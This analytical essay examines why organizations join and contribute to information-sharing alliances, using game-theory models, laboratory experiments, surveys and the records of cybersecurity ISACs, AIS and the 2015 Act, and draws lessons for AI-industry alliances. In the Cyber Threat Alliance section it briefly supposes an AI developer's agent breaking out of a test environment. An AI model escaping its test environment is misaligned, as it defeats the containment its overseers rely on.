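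Now suppose they expect to continue indefinitely, and B will share until A withholds and then stop for good. By withholding, A gains an extra $100,000 this year but loses $200,000 in every later year. Sharing is better for A if it values a dollar next year at 33 cents or more today. Most established companies are more patient than that, although one that expects to run out of money or leave the alliance soon may not be. The threat also fails if both firms know in advance when the arrangement will end, because neither has anything to lose by withholding in the final year, which undermines the threat in earlier years.

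B can carry out its threat only if it knows that A withheld something. A's silence doesn't prove this, because A may have had nothing to share that year. If B has a 25 per cent chance each year of discovering that A is withholding, sharing is worthwhile for A only if it values next year's dollar at 67 cents or more. If the chance is 10 per cent, A must value it at 83 cents or more. If B can never find out, A will not share, however patient it is.

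Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, show that firms can cooperate even when the evidence about who is disclosing information is unreliable. In one version of their model, an outside monitor, such as a government body or a research group, judges whether each firm has disclosed everything and publishes its findings. The monitor sometimes misses a firm that is withholding information and sometimes accuses an honest one.

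The simple threat is risky because honest firms can be falsely accused. If each of two honest firms has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly accused each year, and one accusation ends the arrangement, it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Naghizadeh and Liu construct a milder penalty for the two-firm case. When the monitor accuses only one firm, some future benefits move from that firm to the other. An alliance might do this by raising the accused firm's dues and lowering the other's. In the version that treats the firms alike, nothing changes if the monitor accuses both.

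The penalty must be large enough that a firm does not gain on average by withholding. In the model, it must be at least the cost of disclosure divided by the difference between the monitor's probability of accusing a firm that withholds and its probability of accusing an honest one. If disclosure costs $100,000 and the monitor catches 90 per cent of withholders and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest firms, the minimum penalty is about $118,000. If the monitor catches 60 per cent and wrongly accuses 20 per cent, the minimum rises to $250,000. Honest firms would sometimes have to pay the penalty, which might deter them from joining.

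Members can also do without a monitor by watching each other for signs of unreported breaches and pooling what they see. This version needs at least three members, so that someone other than the two under suspicion can tell which of them withheld. Naghizadeh and Liu keep the reports truthful by designing the penalties so that a member's report never affects its own payoff. The member then has no reason to lie, but also no reason to spend money on watching the others. The model avoids this problem by assuming monitoring is free.

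Their results show that honest sharing can last if firms are patient enough, but not how patient firms must be. The results also do not show that firms will end up sharing. If every member expects the others to withhold, each does best by withholding, however long the alliance lasts.

Some alliances count members' contributions. For example, the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, has a minimum-contribution rule. Counting reports is easier than judging whether a member has held back its most serious failure, but a company could meet a quota with routine warnings and keep the embarrassing cases to itself.

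Expulsion is also a weaker threat when more information reaches outsiders. Suppose the firm in the table belongs to a larger alliance that would expel it for withholding and carry on without it. If an expelled firm still gets a quarter of the information's value, it will share as long as it values next year's dollar at 44 cents or more. If it gets three quarters, expulsion is no punishment, because the firm receives $225,000 a year without disclosing anything, which is more than the $200,000 it gains as an honest member.

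### The unmeasured cost of admitting a failure

The $100,000 disclosure cost in the table is invented, and much depends on it. None of the four models measures what a company loses by admitting that its system failed. Gordon and colleagues leave this cost out of their formal model. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that it rises with the amount a firm shares, while Naghizadeh and Liu combine it with paperwork and lost business. Tsoy includes the reputational damage from an accident, but not any separate damage from telling other companies about it.

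Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies, from 2003 and 2004, which found that companies' market value fell after security breaches became public. These studies did not measure the harm from reporting a breach confidentially to an alliance. That harm might be smaller because investors and customers never hear of the report, or larger if a competitor uses it to win a contract. The fall in market value also reflects damage from the breach itself, which the company would suffer even if it told no one.

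A company deciding whether to report a failure has to compare admitting it with trying to hide it. Suppose a confidential report would cost the company $100,000, while silence carries a one-in-four chance of a scandal that would cost $500,000. The expected cost of silence is $125,000, so if reporting removes the risk of the scandal, the company does better to report, even if it will never deal with the alliance again. Operators whose agents deal with other companies' agents may often be in this position, because those companies have their own records of part of what happened.

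## Experiments and surveys on joining and sharing

The models so far assume that organizations calculate correctly and care only about their own payoffs. Laboratory experiments instead observe the choices of volunteers, usually students, who play for money in games whose costs and benefits the researchers set. Surveys and interviews reach the people who decide whether to pass on a threat report, but they rely on self-reports.

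### Moving to a group with sanctions

In an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006, players could move between a group that could punish and reward its members and a group that could do neither. Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) describes the experiment and several follow-ups.

The 84 participants played in seven sets of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, every player chose one of the two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into that group's common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, whether or not they had contributed. In a group of 12, a player got back only about 0.13 tokens for each token they contributed. But if all 12 contributed their 20 tokens, each got back 32.

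Players then received another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning group, they could see what each member had contributed and spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Players could also free ride on punishment, because the punisher pays for it and the whole group benefits if the punished member then contributes more.

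In the first round, only 36.9 per cent of players chose the sanctioning group. They contributed 12.7 tokens on average, against 7.3 in the other group, but earned less (38.1 tokens against 44.4) because punishment was heavy. By the last round, 92.9 per cent were in the sanctioning group and contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens, while the few who remained outside contributed nothing.

From the fifth round, generous members of the sanctioning group earned more than free riders outside it. Before that, the group depended on 11 of the 84 players, who joined it in the first round, contributed at least 15 tokens and also paid to punish others. Most later arrivals adapted at once, and about a quarter of those who switched went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

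Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories between October 2019 and July 2021 (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The table shows their results beside the figures they give for the original experiment.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Tokens contributed with sanctions, last round | Tokens contributed without sanctions, last round |
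|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 37% | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 |

(Their figure of 3.2 for the original's sanction-free group differs from Gürerk's zero, but contributions there were very low on either figure.)

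Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more than outsiders in the last round. The early reluctance did not recur, as at least half the players in every laboratory chose the sanctioning group at the start. These players earned between 8 and 11 tokens less than outsiders in the first round.

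The experiment therefore shows that a demanding scheme can cost its first members money, but it gives no good reason to think that people generally avoid such schemes. Most of the players who held back joined once they could see that joining was profitable. After every round, the experimenters showed them the contributions and earnings of every player in both groups, without names. An operator outside an AI alliance sees a list of members and some press releases, and may have to pay for a year's membership to learn whether joining is profitable, which the players learned in minutes.

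In one follow-up, Gürerk told new players how earlier players had fared before they chose between a group whose members could punish each other and one without sanctions. These players were significantly less reluctant to join the punishing group than players who were not told, and they reached full cooperation sooner and punished each other less. An alliance that can show what its first members received might likewise recruit others without offering any new benefit.

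Gürerk also tested rewards and punishment separately. A group that could only punish did as well as the original sanctioning group. In a group that could only reward, contributions began fairly high and then fell to low levels, apparently because generous players rewarded people who were already generous. This result is a reason not to rely on members to reward one another for good reports, but it does not show that the member-only benefits in Kurishita's proposal would fail. Other members paid for the rewards in these groups, and in the original experiment a reward token was worth no more to the recipient than it cost the giver. A shared test environment can be worth far more to members than it costs to run.

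### When outsiders benefit too

Players in the sanction-free group got nothing from the sanctioning group's pool, which makes the sanctioning group resemble Buchanan's swimming club. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied the harder case, in which outsiders benefit as much as members.

The experiment put players in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player had 20 points a round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four players. Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organization that would bind its members to contribute all 20 points. The volunteers learned their number and then voted on whether to form the organization, and a single vote against stopped it. Members shared its running cost of 2 points a round.

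An organization with m members therefore gives each of them 8 × m − 2/m points. The table shows what everyone earns if outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Points per member | Points per outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Three players who cared only about their own points would go ahead, since each would gain 3.3 points. Knowing this, the fourth would stay out and collect 44 points instead of 31.5. This matches Barrett's prediction for treaties that an agreement forms but is only just large enough to be worthwhile. In a second version of the game, each contributed point returned 0.65 points to everyone, and two members were enough.

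The 44 people who played the first version formed an organization in 43 per cent of attempts, and another 44 people who played the second did so in 61 per cent. Of the organizations formed, 83 per cent in the first version and 68 per cent in the second included all four players. In the first version, players formed an organization 23 per cent of the time when exactly three volunteered and 69 per cent when all four did, rising to 94 per cent for four volunteers in the last five rounds.

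Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness. A member of a three-player organization finishes 20.7 points behind the outsider. In their model, the member would refuse if each point of that gap felt as bad as losing about a sixth of a point. Members may also have refused as a tactic, because the same four people played together again in the next round, when a holdout who had just got nothing might volunteer to join.

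The results were closer to all or nothing than the theory predicts. Over the whole game, the option of forming an organization raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the first version. In the second, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be due to chance. Even in the first version, more than half of all attempts to form an organization failed, including many by groups of three players who would each have gained from going ahead.

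This suggests that an agreement among AI companies might attract more signatories if it took effect only once every important rival had signed. Such a condition is practical only for a small group. If each company is independently 95 per cent likely to sign, the chance that all of them sign is 81 per cent with four companies but only 8 per cent with 50.

Companies may also react differently from the players. A manager who answers to shareholders might accept 23.3 points and ignore what the outsider earns. But the players were not competing with each other, while an AI company that pays for safety work could lose customers to a rival that does not. Members of the game's alliance also could not break their commitments, because the computer contributed their points for them.

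### What people in sharing schemes report

Everyone in these games knew exactly what a contribution cost and what it returned, whereas security staff have to guess at both. In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) surveyed people who exchange threat information through the Swiss government's Reporting and Analysis Centre for Information Assurance. It is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body that the firms of a sector use to warn one another about attacks, and it serves operators of critical infrastructure such as banks, power grids and telecommunications networks.

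The researchers sent an online questionnaire to all the center's participants and analyzed a sample of 262. Alain Mermoud called the response rate "extraordinary". A high response rate makes it less likely that the respondents were mostly enthusiasts. The questionnaire measured how often and how intensively people shared information. It also used psychometric scales, which combine answers to several related questions into a score for one attitude.

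Mermoud (2019), in *Three Articles on the Behavioral Economics of Security Information Sharing*, lists the five factors that the team expected to be linked to sharing: a person's attitude to it, the expectation that others would reciprocate, the burden of carrying it out, reputation and trust. People who found sharing more burdensome did less of it, and this link was statistically significant. Mermoud's policy recommendations therefore concentrate on reducing that burden.

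Every respondent already belonged to the center, so the survey is evidence about contributing rather than joining. It somewhat supports the idea that obstacles hold back people who are willing to cooperate. An alliance could test this with little effort by shortening its reporting form before it designs new rewards.

The causation may also be reversed, since someone who files a report every week gets quicker at it and may then find sharing less burdensome. And because respondents reported both their attitudes and their own sharing, a person annoyed with the center might have answered both sets of questions negatively.

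*Exploration of best practices for cybersecurity information sharing*, a study from the Dutch national cybersecurity center (NCSC), draws on a literature review and interviews with six members of three sharing initiatives. Expertise, trust and membership requirements were among the factors that came up most often. Members valued colleagues with distinctive, specialized knowledge, and the study stresses that trust takes time to develop. Six interviews are too few to rank these factors, but they suggest that members care who the other members are. An alliance that admits everyone to reach critical mass sooner may become less useful to the experts it most needs.

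Studies of members leave out companies that considered joining but decided not to. A survey of 500 security professionals by McAfee Labs, the research arm of a security software company, included people outside sharing schemes. According to FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data*, 91 per cent said they would be interested, but only 42 per cent were active in a sharing initiative. More than a third were hesitant to share even if others shared in return. Expressing interest in a survey doesn't commit anyone to joining, so an AI alliance should not base its budget on such answers.

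### What AI vendors tell public buyers

Interviews are more informative when researchers can check them against what people did. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people at companies that sell AI systems and ten officials at public agencies, and read 39 disclosures that such companies had written.

The disclosures were answers to the FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about how an AI system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created the form and publishes completed copies in a searchable registry. Vendors generally have to complete it before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

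Vendors saw three rewards in filling in the form. It brought attention, which mattered most to small companies, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. It let vendors show how they differed from competitors. It could also begin a lasting relationship with a government customer, and one vendor had found that companies that shared more got better opportunities.

Companies completed the form in return for these rewards, but many did not answer its hardest questions. Kuehnert and colleagues scored the answers on a three-point scale. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on the system's purpose. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named or alluded to a performance measure without giving a number.

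In the interviews, most vendors nevertheless supported more rigorous evaluation, often as a way to stand out. They held back because anything they wrote to a government could become a public record and competitors would read it. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". Some could not have answered anyway, because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training.

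The coalition's review mainly checked that forms were complete, so a vendor that answered vaguely got the same place in the registry as one that answered precisely. Some buyers did not want technical detail, and one official cared only about whether a product solved the problem. A vendor that published an unflattering error rate would therefore take a risk for little reward. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments use the FactSheet as a starting point for discussion and add independent audits and trials.

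An alliance could remove some of the vendors' worries by keeping reports confidential, but it would still have to address their fear of competitors, who might be fellow members. The vendors in the study were also small, with at most 200 employees. A large AI developer needs exposure less, has more lawyers, and trains the models that these vendors knew so little about.

### Comparing behavior with stated motives

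The experiments and the FactSheets both suggest that people contribute more when someone examines and responds to what they contribute. Players who moved to the sanctioning group usually gave more immediately, and the vendors gave little detail to a coalition that hardly checked for it. Neither result supports the assumption that an organization attracted by the benefits of membership will contribute once it joins.

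The experiments point to punishment as a way to encourage sharing, but practitioners emphasize trust. One official recalled that a vendor had answered candidly because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the questions were not a trap. Both findings can hold if an alliance penalizes members for staying silent but not for failures they admit. Players in the laboratory could see exactly how much each person had held back. An alliance usually cannot see what its members withhold, so if it punished only the failures it could see, it would punish the members that had honestly disclosed them.

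Stated motives need particular caution when law and reputation are involved. A company that joined to forestall regulation has an incentive to tell an interviewer that it values the threat intelligence. The employee who answers may even believe this, since that person is often not the executive who decided to join. Experiments avoid this problem because they record choices, but the players in Amsterdam had much less at stake than a company does. They earned about €24 for two hours and did not have to answer to a board for a leaked incident report.

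An alliance with a waiting list, as Nvidia's had in July, could run a better test without asking organizations for their reasons. It could show a random half of its applicants what existing members had received, then compare how many in each half joined and how much they reported in their first year.

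## The membership record of cybersecurity sharing alliances

Cybersecurity alliances have been recruiting members for more than 25 years. The evidence from them is observational, but the members had real money and secrets at stake.

In May 1998, President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 encouraged the private owners of critical infrastructure to set up what became the first information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The directive didn't require any company to join, so ISAC membership reflects voluntary choices, although regulators were watching some of the members when they chose.

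### The financial sector's center

Banks set up the first sharing center, FS-ISAC, which opened in 1999. Members pay annual dues that rise with firm size, so a community bank pays a small fraction of what a global bank pays. In return, they receive alerts and analysts' reports, can consult each other during an attack, and take part in exercises. Members largely choose what to contribute. A bank that pays its dues can keep receiving alerts even if it never reports an attack, and the economic models predict that firms will withhold information under this arrangement.

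FS-ISAC makes reporting less risky in two ways. A member can submit a report without its name, so competitors learn about the attack but not who the victim was. Members also label information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of handling rules used by many security organizations. Red information stays with the people who received it, amber information can go to those in the recipient's organization who need it, green information can circulate in the wider security community, and clear information can go to anyone. A bank can therefore warn a few peers about a weakness it has not yet fixed without telling the whole industry.

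When reports are anonymous, however, members cannot tell a bank that reports every month from one that never does, so they lose the threat that sustains sharing in the repeated game. The center's staff could keep a private tally, but then they would have to enforce sharing themselves. FS-ISAC's rules suit an industry in which embarrassment is the main obstacle to sharing, but they do less to prevent free riding.

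FS-ISAC's membership grew from a small group of large institutions to several thousand firms. Its alerts may have attracted them, but cyberattacks and regulators may also have prompted them to join. Attackers repeatedly disrupted the websites of major American banks in 2012 and 2013, and in November 2014 the council through which US banking regulators coordinate their examinations recommended that institutions of all sizes join FS-ISAC. A small bank that joined the following spring may have wanted the threat intelligence or may have wanted to satisfy its examiner. In either case, a bank with no security analysts has little to report, so the growth in membership is better evidence of demand for warnings than of their supply.

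### A free service that lost most of its participants

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) charged no dues, and in most industries no regulator recommended joining it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build a channel for receiving threat information from companies. The department launched AIS in March 2016, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it.

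AIS shares indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as a malicious internet address or the sender of a phishing email. A participant signs the terms of use, connects its systems and submits indicators in a standard machine-readable format. Software flags any personal information, and an analyst removes it if it isn't directly related to the threat. CISA then sends the indicators out on one of three feeds: one for federal agencies, one open to every participant, and one for organizations that have signed a closer cooperation agreement. A recipient's security software can use the indicators to detect or block an attack without anyone reading a report.

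The yearly figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The indicator counts include defensive measures, such as detection rules.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
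| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

An earlier report from the same office, published in September 2024, found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that the sharing of indicators fell by 93 per cent over the same period, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The two declines came mostly in different years. In 2021 the number of participants fell by half, while the volume of indicators fell by 18 per cent. In 2022 the volume fell by 92 per cent and the number of participants by a tenth.

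The year's total fell by 9.1 million indicators, mainly because one federal agency, which the inspector general did not name, stopped supplying about 9 million. The agency had unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system to AIS, so its departure is hardly evidence about what motivates companies. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA also attributed the drop partly to a federal partner.

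The fall in participants is harder to explain. The 2024 report attributed it partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping data suppliers. CISA paused its promotion of AIS in May 2022 without explaining why, and at least one major stakeholder discovered the service only through its own research. Staff had planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS to data suppliers, but the agency reorganized its offices and never launched it. These failures could have kept new participants away, but the largest loss had already appeared in the 2021 figures, before the pause.

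SANS, a cybersecurity training organization that disputes part of the 2024 report, notes that CISA moved to a new version of the system, AIS 2.0, in March 2022. A new version can make participants repeat engineering work, and some may have decided that it wasn't worth doing again. Like the pause in promotion, though, the new version arrived after the 2021 count, so it explains the later losses better than the earlier ones, unless participants left in anticipation.

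Poor record-keeping may also have distorted the figures. In *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), the DHS Office of Inspector General reported that it could not validate the rise in indicators that CISA claimed for 2020. The participant numbers also came from CISA, so although they show that direct participation fell substantially, they probably do not show precisely when or why.

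### What participants got from AIS

AIS was free throughout, so price can't explain why participants left. The poor quality of the information is a more plausible reason. Federal and private participants told the inspector general's staff for the 2022 report that most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. An analyst can do little with an internet address without knowing what the attacker did with it or whether the attacker still uses it.

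However, the same complaint dates back to the start of the programme. In its first review, published in November 2017, the office found that the system emphasized speed and volume over quality. It repeated the criticism in *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) and attributed the problem partly to the small number of participants that contributed any indicators. Yet the number of participants almost tripled between 2016 and 2020, so if weak benefits discouraged organizations, the effect took several years to appear.

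That delay is understandable, because organizations can sign up for a free service just to see what they get. In a January 2016 memorandum, the White House also told federal agencies to take part. The record therefore fits a version of the benefits explanation in which organizations join because of low cost and official encouragement, then stay or leave depending on their experience of the service. It doesn't prove that version, because nobody appears to have asked the roughly 200 former participants why they left.

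Organizations could also get much of the information without joining, because some ISACs and commercial security products pass AIS indicators on to their own members and customers. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes a security center at the Treasury that chose not to connect to AIS and obtained the department's indicators through AlienVault, which combines feeds from many sources. In the earlier formula, s was close to 1, so an organization gave up little by staying out.

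The fall in participants overstates the loss of protection, because an organization that disconnected from AIS but kept a commercial feed might have received almost the same indicators, perhaps with more context.

Even a free feed takes labor to use. The Justice Department reported that organizing the data takes more labor as more of it arrives, and the Energy Department described "information-sharing fatigue" among its industry partners. An additional contributor to AIS could make membership less valuable by adding unsorted indicators when analysts already had trouble getting through the existing ones. In the simple model, each additional contributor makes membership more valuable.

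CISA has tried to reduce this burden by scoring its confidence in each indicator, so that participants can filter out those with lower scores. The Commerce Department bought third-party software to add the missing context.

### Why the rebound in volume means little

In 2024 the volume of indicators rose almost tenfold. The DHS Office of Inspector General traced most of the increase to one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on data from its own customers. The company supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. All other participants together therefore supplied between 1.1 and 1.8 million, not far above the total for 2023.

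Larger volumes did not reliably reach the agencies that use the indicators, either. The Justice Department received 184,310 indicators through AIS in 2023 and 123,172 in 2024. The Energy Department's count rose by about half, to 274,972, but that was less than 3 per cent of what AIS shared in 2024. Agencies may sensibly filter out indicators they don't need, but if so, the tenfold rise consisted mostly of indicators that these two departments did not need.

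The inspector general asked 135 participants what they thought of AIS. Only ten replied, all of them private organizations, and they said it was useful for protecting their systems. Their answers deserve some weight, because companies seldom keep a connection running for no reason. But the ten may not be representative, since they had stayed when most others left and had chosen to reply. No review of AIS estimated how many attacks it had prevented. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants in 2024, although organizations that receive the indicators indirectly also benefit.

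An alliance that copied AIS would offer a service that members could easily join, leave or do without. It would also depend on whichever one or two members contributed most. The planned AI-ISAC could have the same dependence on a few members, because so few companies run the most capable systems.

### Contribution as a condition of membership

The Cyber Threat Alliance took the opposite approach by requiring a minimum contribution from its members. The security companies Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec founded it in 2014, and it became an independent non-profit in 2017.

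The alliance first set the minimum as a daily number of new malware samples, excluding those already widely available. It later adopted a points system that gives more credit for context, such as the stage of an attack at which an indicator appeared. This addresses the main complaint about AIS, where an internet address with no context counted as much as a well-documented one. The alliance also treats names differently from FS-ISAC. It conceals victims' identities but shows members which company submitted the information, so they can see which companies are contributing their share.

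Every active member contributes because companies that don't contribute cannot stay, so universal contribution doesn't show that the rule increases sharing. Testing that would require comparing how much the same companies share with and without the rule, either before and after a change in the minimum or between a forum with a quota and one without. The alliance's record offers no clean comparison of that kind. The alliance has a few dozen members while FS-ISAC has thousands, which is at least consistent with the idea that a contribution rule keeps out organizations that mainly want to receive information.

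Security vendors can also meet a quota more easily than most organizations. They routinely collect malware from their customers' machines, and reporting an attack on a customer does not expose a failure of their own. A hospital or a bank has far fewer attacks to report, and more of them are embarrassing. An AI developer would be somewhere in between. It could regularly report attempts to misuse its models, as a vendor reports malware, but a report that its own agent broke out of a test environment would be more like a bank's report of a theft, because it would expose the developer's own failure.

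A points system could account for this by giving far more credit for the second kind of report. Someone would then have to decide how many routine indicators an admission is worth, and members would have an incentive to produce whatever the system overvalued.

### The lapses of the 2015 Act

FS-ISAC, AIS and the Cyber Threat Alliance differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of one incentive. A sudden change in the rules for organizations that already share information should be more informative, and Congress has unintentionally made several such changes.

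The 2015 Act removes several legal risks of sharing. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), it exempts companies from antitrust liability for exchanging cyber threat information and protects them from liability for monitoring their own systems. The information they share is exempt from public-records requests and keeps any legal privilege or trade-secret protection it had. Federal agencies can use it only for limited purposes.

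Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, then let it run out:

- On 1 October 2025 the Act lapsed as a government shutdown began.
- On 12 November 2025 Congress revived it until 30 January 2026.
- After a second lapse of a few days, President Trump signed another extension on 3 February 2026. It ran to 30 September and, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains, applied retroactively from the original expiry date.
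- In September 2026 a stopgap funding law carried the Act into December.

At the start of December 2026 the Act was therefore in force, but only until the 11th. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's version of the annual defense bill would extend it through 2035. The Senate's version would not, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still listed the December deadline as upcoming.

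If legal risk is the main thing holding companies back, sharing should have dropped sharply when the protection lapsed. CISA officials expected some fall in the number of indicators if the Act expired. Yet Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) describes the first lapse as having only a limited effect on actual sharing. The article gives no figures, so this is an informed impression, not a measurement.

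Even if the effect over those six weeks was small, that would not show that the Act is unimportant. The Act still covered information that companies had shared before it expired. Many lawyers would have expected Congress to renew it, and the later retroactive extension benefited companies that had kept sharing. Automated feeds also keep running until somebody switches them off. Legal worries are more likely to stop voluntary conversations, such as a security chief telling a rival about a break-in that is still under way, and a count of indicators does not include those conversations.

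The shutdown began on the same day as the first lapse and disrupted the agencies that receive reports, so either could explain a fall in sharing with the government. The second lapse was too short to reveal much. Sharing between companies would be a cleaner measure because it doesn't depend on federal employees, but it takes place in private.

Business groups make much stronger claims for the law. In November 2026, 35 associations told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry associations warned earlier in the year that a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, fundamentally at risk, and said the administration shared that view. These groups know their members' lawyers better than an outsider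 does, but they would ask for liability protection whether or not it changed how much their members shared.

The longer record casts doubt on whether legal protection is enough. The Act was in force throughout the period when AIS lost two thirds of its participants. In the reviews for 2023 and 2024, the Justice Department still reported that some companies feared antitrust problems from sharing, eight years after Congress had exempted them. Other companies thought that cooperating with law enforcement might lead to trouble with regulators or harm their business, and legal protection does little to address commercial worries.

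The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General offers slight reassurance about the first of those fears. It reports that senior prosecutors who review computer-intrusion cases generally could not recall one in which information shared under the Act was used as evidence. However, the Justice Department doesn't count such cases, and a company is likely to worry more about a regulator or a customer's lawsuit than about a criminal trial of its attacker.

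The Act therefore looks more like a precondition for some kinds of sharing than a reason to share. Its first ten years suggest that the similar antitrust protection proposed for AI companies would permit sharing but not necessarily lead to it.

### When public support is withdrawn

State and local governments have their own center, MS-ISAC, which began in 2003. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it, and for most of its history federal money kept membership free. More than 18,000 organizations had joined by 2025, including small towns, school districts and public utilities. The federal funding agreement ended on 30 September 2025, and the center moved to paid membership.

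In principle, this directly tests whether members value a sharing center at what it costs, which free membership could not show. But departures are hard to interpret. Some of the 18,000 members probably seldom opened an alert, and losing them would shrink the membership without reducing sharing or security. Others may have valued the service highly but had no budget for it, and a membership list does not distinguish them from members that saw no point in paying.

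The fee's effect is also hard to isolate because the center lost its federal funding on the last day before the 2015 Act lapsed and the shutdown began. A county that stopped reporting attacks that October could have done so because of the fee, the lapse of the law, the closed federal offices, or all three. Comparing counties whose state bought membership for them with similar counties that had to buy their own would separate the fee's effect from the others, since the lapse and the shutdown affected both groups.

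The more practical lesson for an AI alliance is that a large membership does not make it self-supporting if most of the value comes from the center. MS-ISAC had a subsidy for two decades and far more members than any plausible critical mass. But many of those members had little information to offer each other, and much of what they received came from the center's own staff and monitoring services, which needed continued funding.

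In March 2025, DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had let government officials and company representatives discuss threats and plans without the public notice and open meetings that federal law normally requires of advisory committees. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, has prompted a dispute over how far participants should be protected from liability for what they say there.

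That dispute is some evidence about incentives, since companies would not spend effort on the terms of a forum they did not intend to use. The evidence is weak, because asking for protection takes little effort. CIPAC also dealt mainly in plans and advice, so a count of shared threat indicators would not reflect its disappearance or its successor's arrival. Attendance would be easier to track, but it would not show whether a company had started sending a lobbyist instead of its head of security.

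### Eight telecom companies start again

On 19 May 2026, eight American communications companies announced their own center, the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC). The founders are AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) gives their reasons: threats were becoming more sophisticated and evolving quickly with AI, no single company could see all of them, and the sector needed faster, actionable information.

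The first of the four explanations would predict these benefits, but the companies could already get them from COMM-ISAC, the sector's existing center. COMM-ISAC dates from 1984 and brings together government agencies and private communications and technology companies. The founders chose to set up and staff a second body alongside it. A company that wanted only to look cooperative could have issued a statement about COMM-ISAC instead.

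The new center differs from the old one mainly in who belongs to it and who controls it. All eight founders are communications companies, and their chief information security officers make up the board. Eight people who meet regularly can get to know one another and notice who never contributes information, which fits Olson's argument about small groups. The choice suggests that these companies needed a group in which they could speak frankly more than they needed another channel for sharing information.

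Government pressure is another possible explanation. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had targeted American telecommunications networks, so the companies had good reason to show the US government that they were responding. The end of CIPAC and the two lapses of the 2015 Act may also have made a privately run body more attractive than one built around the government. The announcement mentions none of this, but companies would not admit to such motives in a press release.

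The response to Salt Typhoon also shows how hard it is to establish that cooperation improves security. Wiley Rein credits collaboration between companies, the FBI and other agencies with containing the intruders in the United States and warning 80 other countries, and argues that the 2015 Act made the response stronger. These results are closer to a security outcome than anything in the AIS figures. But the account comes from a law firm that advises companies in the field, and nobody can observe how the response would have gone without the Act or without any ISAC.

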